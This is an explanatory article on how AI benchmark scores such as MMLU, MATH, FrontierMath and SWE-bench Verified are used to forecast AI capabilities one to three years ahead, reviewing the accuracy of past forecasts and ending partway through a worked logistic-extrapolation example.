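# Using benchmarks to predict what AI systems will be able to do one to three years ahead

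## What is a benchmark, and what does a forecast from one claim?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Each new model gets the same tasks, a program marks its answers, and its score is the share it gets right. Because the tasks stay the same, scores from different years can go on one chart. Forecasters extend the line on that chart to estimate the best system's score in one, two or three years. The estimate is of a score, but most people who read it want to know what AI will be able to do by then.

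### From answers to a score

Multiple choice is the simplest case. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Many of the questions come from practice exams that anyone can find online. An easy question in the benchmark is how many numbers the list 25, 26, ..., 100 contains (76). A hard one is which damaged blood vessel explains a patient's low calcium after a thyroid operation. The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the letter with the highest probability counts as its answer.

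*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) has the same four-option format, but the answer lies in a long text. It contains 6,737 questions about stories and articles of roughly 5,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). One question asks what a character called Russell fears most: being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone, or living forever. The correct answer is being lost and alone. To find out which questions a reader could answer by skimming, the team gave other people 45 seconds per question. The questions that most of them got wrong, about half of the total, form a separate hard subset.

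Mathematics benchmarks usually don't offer multiple-choice options. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, with 5,000 reserved for testing. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different pairs he can choose. The answer is 7. The model writes its working and puts its final answer in a marked box. A program scores only the final answer, comparing it with the reference answer and ignoring differences in format, such as 0.5 for 1/2.

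FrontierMath, made by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, applies the same principle to much harder problems. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. The set has held 338 problems since a large correction in June 2026, and Epoch has published only twelve of them. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones that suit an advanced graduate student, as Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* explains, while the 43 problems in Tier 4 are at research level. The model may run its own Python code while it works. It then submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number, and gets one point or none.

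A programming fault can often be fixed in many ways, so SWE-bench Verified checks a fix by running the code instead of comparing it with a reference answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects, each based on a real report of a fault or request for a change. In one, a user of the algebra library sympy reported that a function crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The model receives the report and the project's code as it stood before the repair, and has to edit the files. The benchmark's software then runs tests that the model has not seen, some of which failed before the human repair and some of which already passed. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimate that about 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer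 less than an hour. OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* cites tests that reject correct fixes and contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

A score means little unless you know what blind guessing and a person would each score. Blind guessing gets 25% on questions with four options and almost nothing on questions with free answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that FrontierMath's designers explicitly required problems to resist guessing. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports the human scores for that benchmark, which come from a contest at MIT.

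| Benchmark | Blind guess | People | An early model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 34.5% (non-specialists), about 90% (experts, estimated) | 43.9% (GPT-3, 2020) | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| QuALITY | 25% | 93.5% | 55.4% (2021) | Pang and colleagues |
| MATH | near 0% | 40% to 90% | 6.9% (2021) | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| FrontierMath | near 0% | 19% (average team), 35% (all teams pooled) | 22% (o4-mini, 2025, on the contest problems) | Epoch AI |
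| SWE-bench Verified | near 0% | nobody measured it | 33.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | OpenAI |

The figures in the human column are less reliable than they look. The MATH range comes from six university students who had an hour to solve 20 problems without a calculator. The best of them, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, lost marks only through arithmetic errors. The expert figure for MMLU is based on the 95th percentile of real exam candidates where such data existed, and on an educated guess where they did not. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI says only that it expects a typical engineer to score below 100%.

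"Human level" on FrontierMath depends on how human performance is measured. About forty strong undergraduates and specialists, in eight teams, had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. The average team solved 19%. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the mix of difficulty in the full benchmark, the team average rose to about 30%, and the share of problems solved by at least one team rose to 52%. A forecast that AI will "pass human level" on FrontierMath by some date could therefore mean passing 19%, 52%, or something in between. A forecast that names a percentage avoids this ambiguity.

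### The frontier score

Forecasters mostly follow the frontier score, the best score any system has reached on a benchmark by a given date. "System" here means a model and its harness, the software that provides its tools, memory and prompts during the test and limits its time or cost.

The frontier score is better to extrapolate than the average over all models, because the average depends on which models are in the pool. If companies release ten small, cheap models for phones, the average falls, even though AI can still do everything it could do the week before. The frontier score can only rise or stay the same. It is also more relevant to what people usually want to know, which is whether any AI system has a given ability.

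A frontier score can rest on one lucky run, and it exists only if somebody ran the test and published the result. Developers also work to raise their scores on the benchmarks they advertise. Epoch AI mentions that some people in the industry have the job of raising the SWE-bench Verified score. The frontier score therefore measures the best published attempt, which may be higher or lower than what the best system would typically score.

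### Two claims in one forecast

Anyone who uses a benchmark to predict what AI will be able to do makes two claims. The score claim is that the frontier score will be X at date T. The capability claim is that a system scoring X will be able to do Y outside the test. Past scores are evidence only for the score claim. Supporting the capability claim requires comparing the test with the work it represents.

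At the start of 2025, for example, the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, surveyed 421 people about what several benchmark scores would be at the end of that year. One of the benchmarks was RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, built it and set the scale so that the starting code scores 0 and human experts score 1. The best system's score was 0.61 at the end of 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 1.1, and the actual score was 1.13, according to Epoch AI's account of the survey.

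The claim about the score was almost exactly right, though the 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems. This does not mean that AI systems now surpass experts at AI research, or that the research can run without people. RE-Bench problems are tidy, with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. Epoch AI calls the benchmark useful but holds that a high score on it does not show that anyone can automate AI research.

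For RE-Bench this is an argument from the design of the test, but METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides a measurement for SWE-bench Verified. METR showed AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests to maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after a correction for their own inconsistency. If that proportion held across the whole benchmark, a system with a score of 60% would produce an acceptable fix for about 30% of the reports, not the 60% that its score might suggest.

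The result may not hold across the whole benchmark. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the twelve projects, which cover 95 of the 500 tasks, and the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on capability. The wording of Y therefore matters, because this evidence contradicts "writes fixes that maintainers accept at the first attempt" but is consistent with "writes a draft that passes the tests and that a person can build on".

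Forecasters can also underrate AI. Participants in the AI Digest survey predicted most of the test scores well but greatly underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and Epoch AI gives the outcome as $30.4 billion.

With mathematics benchmarks, the gap between score and ability arises earlier, in the marking. Only the final answer counts, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* points out that memorised material and shortcuts can produce a correct answer without sound reasoning. Predicting that a system will solve 80% of these problems is therefore different from predicting that it will reason reliably in mathematics.

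### How to state a forecast, and how to mark it

Suppose the frontier score on a benchmark is 40% today, and a forecaster expects 70% in two years. That single number is a point forecast. It doesn't show how sure she is, so she adds a probability distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible scores: a 10% chance of a score below 50%, a 40% chance of 50% to 70%, a 40% chance of 70% to 85%, and a 10% chance of a score above 85%. Her median is still 70%, since she thinks the score is as likely to be above 70% as below it. The range from 50% to 85% is her 80% interval, because she gives it an 80% chance of containing the result.

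Two years later the score is 62%. Her absolute error is 8 percentage points (the unit of difference between two percentages, so that from 40% to 50% is ten points). If she made four other forecasts, and missed by 3, 15, 2 and 12 points, her mean absolute error is the average of all five misses:

(8 + 3 + 15 + 2 + 12) / 5 = 8 points

Whether an 8-point miss is good depends on how much the score changed. On this benchmark the score rose by 22 points, so a forecast of no change would have missed by 22, and her forecast was useful. If the score had risen by only 5 points, a forecast of no change would have been closer than hers. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88% and the outcome was 80.9%, a miss of about 7 points. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 71.7%, so a forecast of no change would have missed by about 9 points, only slightly more than the median forecast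 did.

The outcome of 62% fell inside her 80% interval, but one forecast is very little evidence that she is well calibrated. If she is, about 16 of every 20 such intervals will contain the result. If only nine do, she is overconfident and should widen them. Her intervals also need to be narrow, because an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the result but is useless.

These measures apply only to the score claim. A benchmark comes with a scoring rule, and anyone can look up the result on the agreed date. To grade a capability claim, someone first has to define Y and then measure it, as METR did with its maintainers. Few people have done this, which is one reason records of forecast accuracy consist largely of test scores.

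### Why one to three years

The lead time of a forecast is how far ahead it looks. A forecast a few months ahead depends largely on models that companies are already training or testing, while one that looks one to three years ahead has to allow for several generations of models that do not exist yet. Epoch AI observed at the end of 2025 that a year earlier there was no GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in August 2024, and by the end of 2025 the top score was 80.9%.

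Institutions also need roughly this long to draft rules, settle budgets, and build and test safeguards. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare AI forecasts with the contingencies of defence planning, where planners prepare responses without first agreeing how likely each contingency is. (The report comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of the text, and human researchers checked and revised it.) The report advises governments to decide in advance which observations should make them revise their plans, such as an AI system completing, on its own, software projects that take several weeks. This helps only if the response is ready when the observation is made, and a forecast one to three years ahead leaves time to prepare it.

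Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score so near the ceiling that the test no longer separates them. A new benchmark may therefore stop being informative before a three-year forecast of its scores can be checked.

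## How accurate have past forecasts been?

AI systems reach near-maximum scores on benchmarks so quickly that most of the forecasts we can check today covered only about a year. The record is also short and repeatedly includes the same few benchmarks, especially MATH and FrontierMath.

### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had released MATH, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. Forecasters predicted the best AI score on four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The crowd expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU the crowd expected 57.1%, and the best system reached about 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of the crowd's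 distributions, so the forecasters were overconfident.

The other two benchmarks tested vision. Results on Something Something v2, a collection of short videos of people handling objects, were somewhat better than the forecast of 73.0%. Results on adversarial CIFAR-10, where an attacker slightly alters small pictures so that the model mislabels them, were somewhat worse than the forecast of 70.4%.

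Hypermind's interface may have contributed to the error in the MATH forecast, because it limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, who worked without that limit. They gave only about a 25% chance that the score in 2026 would be higher than the one actually reached in June 2022.

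The forecast of 12.7% was too low because of a single model. Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. Google published the result on the last day the forecasts covered. If it had published a day later, the forecast would have been slightly too high.

In mid-July 2022 Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for June 2023 scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks and explained his reasoning. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both fairly close to the middle. He had expected gains from larger models, more training on mathematics and better step-by-step reasoning. Most of these gains occurred, though he had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data. Two results are a small sample, but his written reasons make it less likely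 that he was just lucky.

Other forecasters had mixed results for the same date. Hypermind's did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, was a little more optimistic than Steinhardt, who judged that it had done slightly better than he had over the two benchmarks together. Its median forecast for MATH, in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, was 76.3%, almost 7 points above the result. The forecast counts as too high because the rules excluded some training data. The paper that reached 69.6% also described a method that used such data and was worth about ten points more.

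The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), between June and October 2022. It had 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on general questions. They had to persuade each other as well as forecast. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's questions had an answer by mid-2025.

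AI surprised both the superforecasters and the experts whose forecasts are reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The superforecasters had given the outcomes on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while the experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. (For a test score, this presumably means the chance of a result at least that high.) In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

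A single outcome with a probability of 20% is unremarkable, but four outcomes on the same side, with an average probability of 9.7%, are much stronger evidence against the superforecasters' accuracy. The four are not independent, though, since one unexpectedly good generation of language models raises all of them together. The superforecasters also started with a poor grasp of the state of AI at the time. In the tournament's opening stage, they put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, only 5 points above what Minerva scored that same summer, and they later raised it.

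### Forecasts since the end of 2024

Respondents to the AI Digest survey, who came close on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, also forecast results on three other benchmarks for the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, where a model does simple jobs on a computer such as adding page numbers to a document, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

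A few dozen respondents explained their numbers. Epoch AI concludes from these explanations that many of them based their Cybench forecasts on how hard the tasks sounded rather than on the trend. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, since a model that wins hacking competitions attracts scrutiny. For SWE-bench Verified, respondents' arguments raised their forecasts. They said that companies train for that benchmark, that its tasks suit reasoning models, and that scores halfway up an S-shaped curve tend to reach the ceiling quickly. Epoch AI's reviewer accepts all of these points and remains slightly puzzled that the score stopped at 80.9%. Epoch AI had run many models on the benchmark, and 87% of the tasks were solved by at least one of them, so there was room for a higher score.

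The median forecast for FrontierMath was less accurate than it looks. It matched the result almost exactly because two errors offset each other. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and partway through the forecasting period OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The 24% was also an uncertain baseline, because it came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI's tests of o3 gave 18.7% at best.

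Other forecasters overreacted to o3 far more. Early in 2025, 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median of 65.7%, with an interquartile range of 52% to 78.5%. The actual score was below 52%. The last Metaculus estimate, from 22 forecasters, was 42.4%. Epoch AI's reviewer admits to a similar mistake, having expected in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50%.

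The survey respondents did well at judging their own uncertainty. On SWE-bench Verified, 87% of their 80% intervals contained the result, and on Cybench 70% did. The average over the five benchmarks was 81%, almost exactly the 80% expected from well-calibrated intervals. But fewer than four in ten respondents gave a usable interval, and there were only five results to check the intervals against. The respondents were also not typical. Most came to the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

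The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has collected forecasts from a broader group since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, who answer monthly surveys alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In 2025 the median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Of the experts, 23% expected 90% or more.

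Those forecasts were out of date after about a year. Benjamin Todd, a writer and panel member, gives a score of 94% for September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd calls his own forecasts better than most but too slow. In August 2025, he had expected 32% by the end of 2026. More than half a year before him, the AI Digest respondents had expected 40% by the end of 2025. Some of the later rise may come from Epoch AI's correction of the test in June 2026.

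The panel's programming forecast proved too low even sooner. It covered the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concludes that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

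As a reader noted in a comment on that report, the hard group contained only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 points. The experts' forecast of 14% meant about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the forecast was too low by about three problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and between them they had solved three different ones.

Todd gives a score of 53% on the same benchmark by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15. The platform changes its problems over time, which may explain the difference from the institute's 33%. The institute's figure is better documented, but both scores are far above 14%.

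Todd's account of a third LEAP question needs more correction. The question concerns METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, here 80%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Todd writes that most people expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 and that AI had reached this by April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 3 hours was the median of the public alone. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's forecast but not the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. Todd also says that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most,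 but the superforecasters' median on this question was the highest of the three.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, two members of the project, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), converted each quantitative prediction for 2025 into a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 0.65, so a change that took ten months in the scenario took about fifteen in reality. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their preliminary estimate to about 0.75.

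Progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than Lifland and Kokotajlo had expected. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Company revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario. For the 80% time horizon, the forecast's accuracy depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the published graph, which contained an error, and 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the model that the project had meant to show.

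The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives a pace between 0.58 and 0.66, while treating every prediction separately gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figures, which are less favorable to them.

### When will AI forecast as well as people?

ForecastBench tests forecasting itself by asking language models for the probabilities of future events, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which made the benchmark, generates half of the questions from data series and takes the rest from prediction platforms. It scores forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% probability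 to an event that happens gets (0.7 - 1)² = 0.09 on that question, and one who always says 50% gets 0.25.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, where lower is better. The best model's score was improving by about 0.016 a year. If that trend continued linearly, the best model would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

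In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched superforecasters, four months before the forecast's central date and well inside its interval. The best system came from Cassi AI. A statistical test found no significant difference in accuracy between that system and the superforecasters (p = 0.41), though this is weaker evidence than showing that there is no difference. The institute calls the results more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI.

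Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer, disputes that models have even matched superforecasters. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human score comes from a single round in July 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss and revise forecasts in teams. The models have since answered different questions. GPT-4.5, for instance, answered none of the superforecasters' questions, so the comparison relies on other models' results and a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

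The questions may also favour machines, because many concern weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to records helps more than judgment does. New systems enter every two weeks, so one may eventually beat the human score by luck, as a LEAP respondent remarked in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

On questions from prediction platforms, systems in the open competition can see the market price, which is itself a forecast, and may copy it. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices, and 26 of its 122 answers matched them exactly. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough answered market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had seen, and none did reliably better after correcting for the number of comparisons. A Cassi system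 and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so. On these questions, then, there is little evidence that AI adds judgment of its own to the market price, and the evidence for the superforecasters is no better.

Comparing AI systems with current human forecasters avoids relying on the old baseline. Metaculus runs tournaments in which its professional forecasters compete with AI systems, and in February Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the professionals by mid-2027. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. The remaining lead is far too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system. At least on short-term questions, the gap has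 nearly closed at about the time the straight-line projection suggested.

### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

The table compares the forecasts with the results. For the XPT, it shows the probability that participants gave to the actual outcome, and for Steinhardt, it shows the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the result fell.

| Who forecast | Made | For | Subject | Forecast | Result |
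|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | Aug-Sep 2021 | Jun 2022 | MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind | Aug-Sep 2021 | Jun 2022 | MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Hypermind | Aug-Sep 2021 | Jun 2022 | Something Something v2 | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Hypermind | Aug-Sep 2021 | Jun 2022 | Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | somewhat lower |
| Steinhardt | Jul 2022 | Jun 2023 | MATH | 41st percentile | 69.6% |
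| Steinhardt | Jul 2022 | Jun 2023 | MMLU | 66th percentile | slightly above his median |
| Metaculus crowd | before Jun 2023 | Jun 2023 | MATH | 76.3% | 69.6% |
| XPT superforecasters / experts | Jun-Oct 2022 | by mid-2025 | MATH | 9.3% / 21.4% chance | happened |
| XPT superforecasters / experts | Jun-Oct 2022 | by mid-2025 | MMLU | 7.2% / 25% chance | happened |
| XPT superforecasters / experts | Jun-Oct 2022 | by mid-2025 | QuALITY | 20.1% / 43.5% chance | happened |
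| XPT superforecasters / experts | Jun-Oct 2022 | by Jul 2025 | Olympiad gold | 2.3% / 8.6% chance | happened |
| AI Digest survey | around end of 2024 | end of 2025 | RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest survey | around end of 2024 | end of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey | around end of 2024 | end of 2025 | Cybench | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | around end of 2024 | end of 2025 | OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
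| AI Digest survey | around end of 2024 | end of 2025 | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Metaculus crowd | early 2025 | end of 2025 | FrontierMath | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| AI 2027 | Apr 2025 | mid-2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 85% | 74.5% |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | 2030 | FrontierMath | 75% | 94% by Sep 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Nov-Dec 2025 | 2026 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% | at least 33% |
| LEAP experts / superforecasters / public | Apr-May 2026 | end of 2026 | 80% time horizon | 3.4 / 3.5 / 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
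| Straight line, ForecastBench | Oct 2025 | open date | parity with superforecasters | Nov 2026 | reported Jul 2026 |

Todd concludes that almost everyone expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, with company leaders as the main exception. The table mostly supports this for broad panels and superforecasters, but less so for people who follow AI closely. Their forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified twice, on MATH in 2023, and on FrontierMath just after o3.

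In each of these overshoots, the score had recently jumped or was already well above its starting level, and the forecasters expected it to keep rising at the same speed. The worst underestimates came when scores were near zero and a new kind of model was about to arrive. A forecast of 12.7% made when the score is 6.9% can be far too low, but it can't be more than about 6 points too high unless the score falls.

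Underestimation also seems to be specific to benchmark scores. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto found no bias in either direction across all the questions together. He notes, however, that some of the other measures have little to do with AI. For example, one set of questions concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

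The XPT forecasters were too optimistic about carbon removal, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

The choice of benchmarks also affects how accurate forecasts appear. Organisers tend to pick tests that people find important and that AI still fails, and AI companies work on the same tests. Adversarial CIFAR-10 has had less attention, which may be why it is the only benchmark in Hypermind's contest where progress was slower than forecast. If half of the questions in these contests had concerned neglected weaknesses of AI, the average error would probably have been different.

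An early review of forecasts, such as Todd's, will find a larger share of forecasts that were too low than a review that waits until every question has closed. This is because a forecast can be proved too low before its due date, but it can't be proved too high until then. For example, the LEAP experts' FrontierMath forecast for 2030 was proved too low in 2026, when the score passed 75%.

### Did errors grow with lead time?

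Prieto found no relation between lead time and accuracy in the Metaculus tournament, where lead times ran from six months to more than six years. The result held when he allowed for the type of question. However, most of the resolved questions had short lead times, and the crowd did only narrowly better than chance on the tournament as a whole. If forecasts were already poor at six months, they had little room to get worse at longer lead times, as one would otherwise expect.

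The table shows no clear link between lead time and error either. Hypermind missed on MATH by 38 points at nine months, while Steinhardt came close at eleven. The experts' forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was out of date within weeks. Errors depended more on whether a model like Minerva or o3 appeared between the forecast and its due date. A longer lead time should make that more likely. In the XPT, the only contest in the table with results at two to three years, all four AI outcomes were higher than most participants expected. But these results come from a single group of people, and much of their surprise came from the same wave of language models. This is too little evidence to tell how fast errors grow at lead times of two or three years.

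### Human judgment against simple rules

In the XPT, the average participant did not beat either of two rules that need no knowledge of the subject: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

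Those comparisons cover all 38 questions, most of which were not about AI. Many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and "no change" is hard to beat on such questions, but benchmark scores change quickly. On the four benchmarks in the AI Digest survey that use percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 percentage points. A forecast of "no change" would have missed by 30, even starting from o3's scores. Forecasters in Hypermind's contest beat "no change" by much less. They missed on MATH by 38 points, compared with 43 for "no change".

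Trend lines are harder for forecasters to beat. Good Judgment reports that in February 2026 the LEAP panel forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. A straight-line projection from October 2025 had AI matching that score in November 2026. The projection looks closer than any of the three medians, although the panel was asked about beating the score rather than matching it.

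In August 2021, there were hardly any results on MATH from which to draw a trend line. Forecasters also have to judge which trend to extend. Todd explains that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older, slower rate. He often set his forecasts about halfway between the two rates, but scores kept rising at the faster one.

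## How is a score that cannot pass 100 per cent extrapolated?

Extending a trend requires choosing its shape as well as its speed. A straight line is the simplest choice, and it often works well enough over a few months. Over one to three years it fails on percentage scores because it continues past 100%. The best score on FrontierMath was 2.0% in December 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. A straight line through these two points reaches 100% in July 2027 and 118% at the end of that year. Extended backwards, it falls below zero less than three weeks before the first point.

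### The logistic curve and the logit

Forecasters therefore usually fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then fast, then flattens below a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, its formula is

y = 1 / (1 + exp(-(at + b)))

Here y is the score as a fraction, t is the time in years, a sets how steeply the curve rises, and b moves it earlier or later. The curve is steepest at 50%, where the score rises by a/4 per year.

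An S-shape is plausible because a benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty. Early improvements add only the few easiest tasks, later ones add the many tasks of medium difficulty, and at the end only a few hard tasks remain. But this is a rough argument, and a benchmark with separate groups of easy and hard tasks would produce a different curve.

The logit turns the curve into a straight line, which is easier to fit and to extend:

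logit(y) = ln(y / (1 - y)) = at + b

The fraction y / (1 - y) is the odds, the number of solved tasks for each unsolved one. A system that scores 20% solves one task for every four it fails, so its odds are 0.25. If the logit rises in a straight line over time, the odds grow by the same factor every year.

| Rise in score | Odds before | Odds after | Factor | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
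| 2% to 4% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 2.04 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 0.111 | 0.136 | 1.23 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.111 | 0.250 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| 80% to 90% | 4 | 9 | 2.25 | 0.81 |

A rise from 2% to 4% is therefore about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as one from 10% to 12%. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow partly because he did not appreciate this. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% in one year and predicts 6% for the next is assuming that progress will slow.

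The whole method takes four steps:

1. List the frontier scores with their dates, leaving out every model that scored below an earlier one.
2. Convert each score to its logit.
3. Fit a straight line to the logits, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points.
4. Read the line at the future date and convert the result back to a score with the first formula.

To find the date at which a given score will arrive, solve the line for time: t = (logit(y) - b) / a.

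Converting scores to logits magnifies the effect of luck on very low scores. On a test of 300 problems, a score of 2% means six correct answers. A seventh correct answer raises the logit by 0.16, about eleven times as much as one extra answer does at 40%. A score of zero has no logit. Some forecasters avoid these problems by fitting the S-curve directly to the percentages, which gives the earliest scores much less influence.

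### FrontierMath as an example

The two FrontierMath scores are enough to show the method. The forecasts in this example are simple arithmetic that nobody published at the time. Time, t, is measured in years from the end of 2025, so December 2024 is -1 and September 2026 is about 0.7.

logit(0.020) = -3.892

logit(0.407) = -0.376

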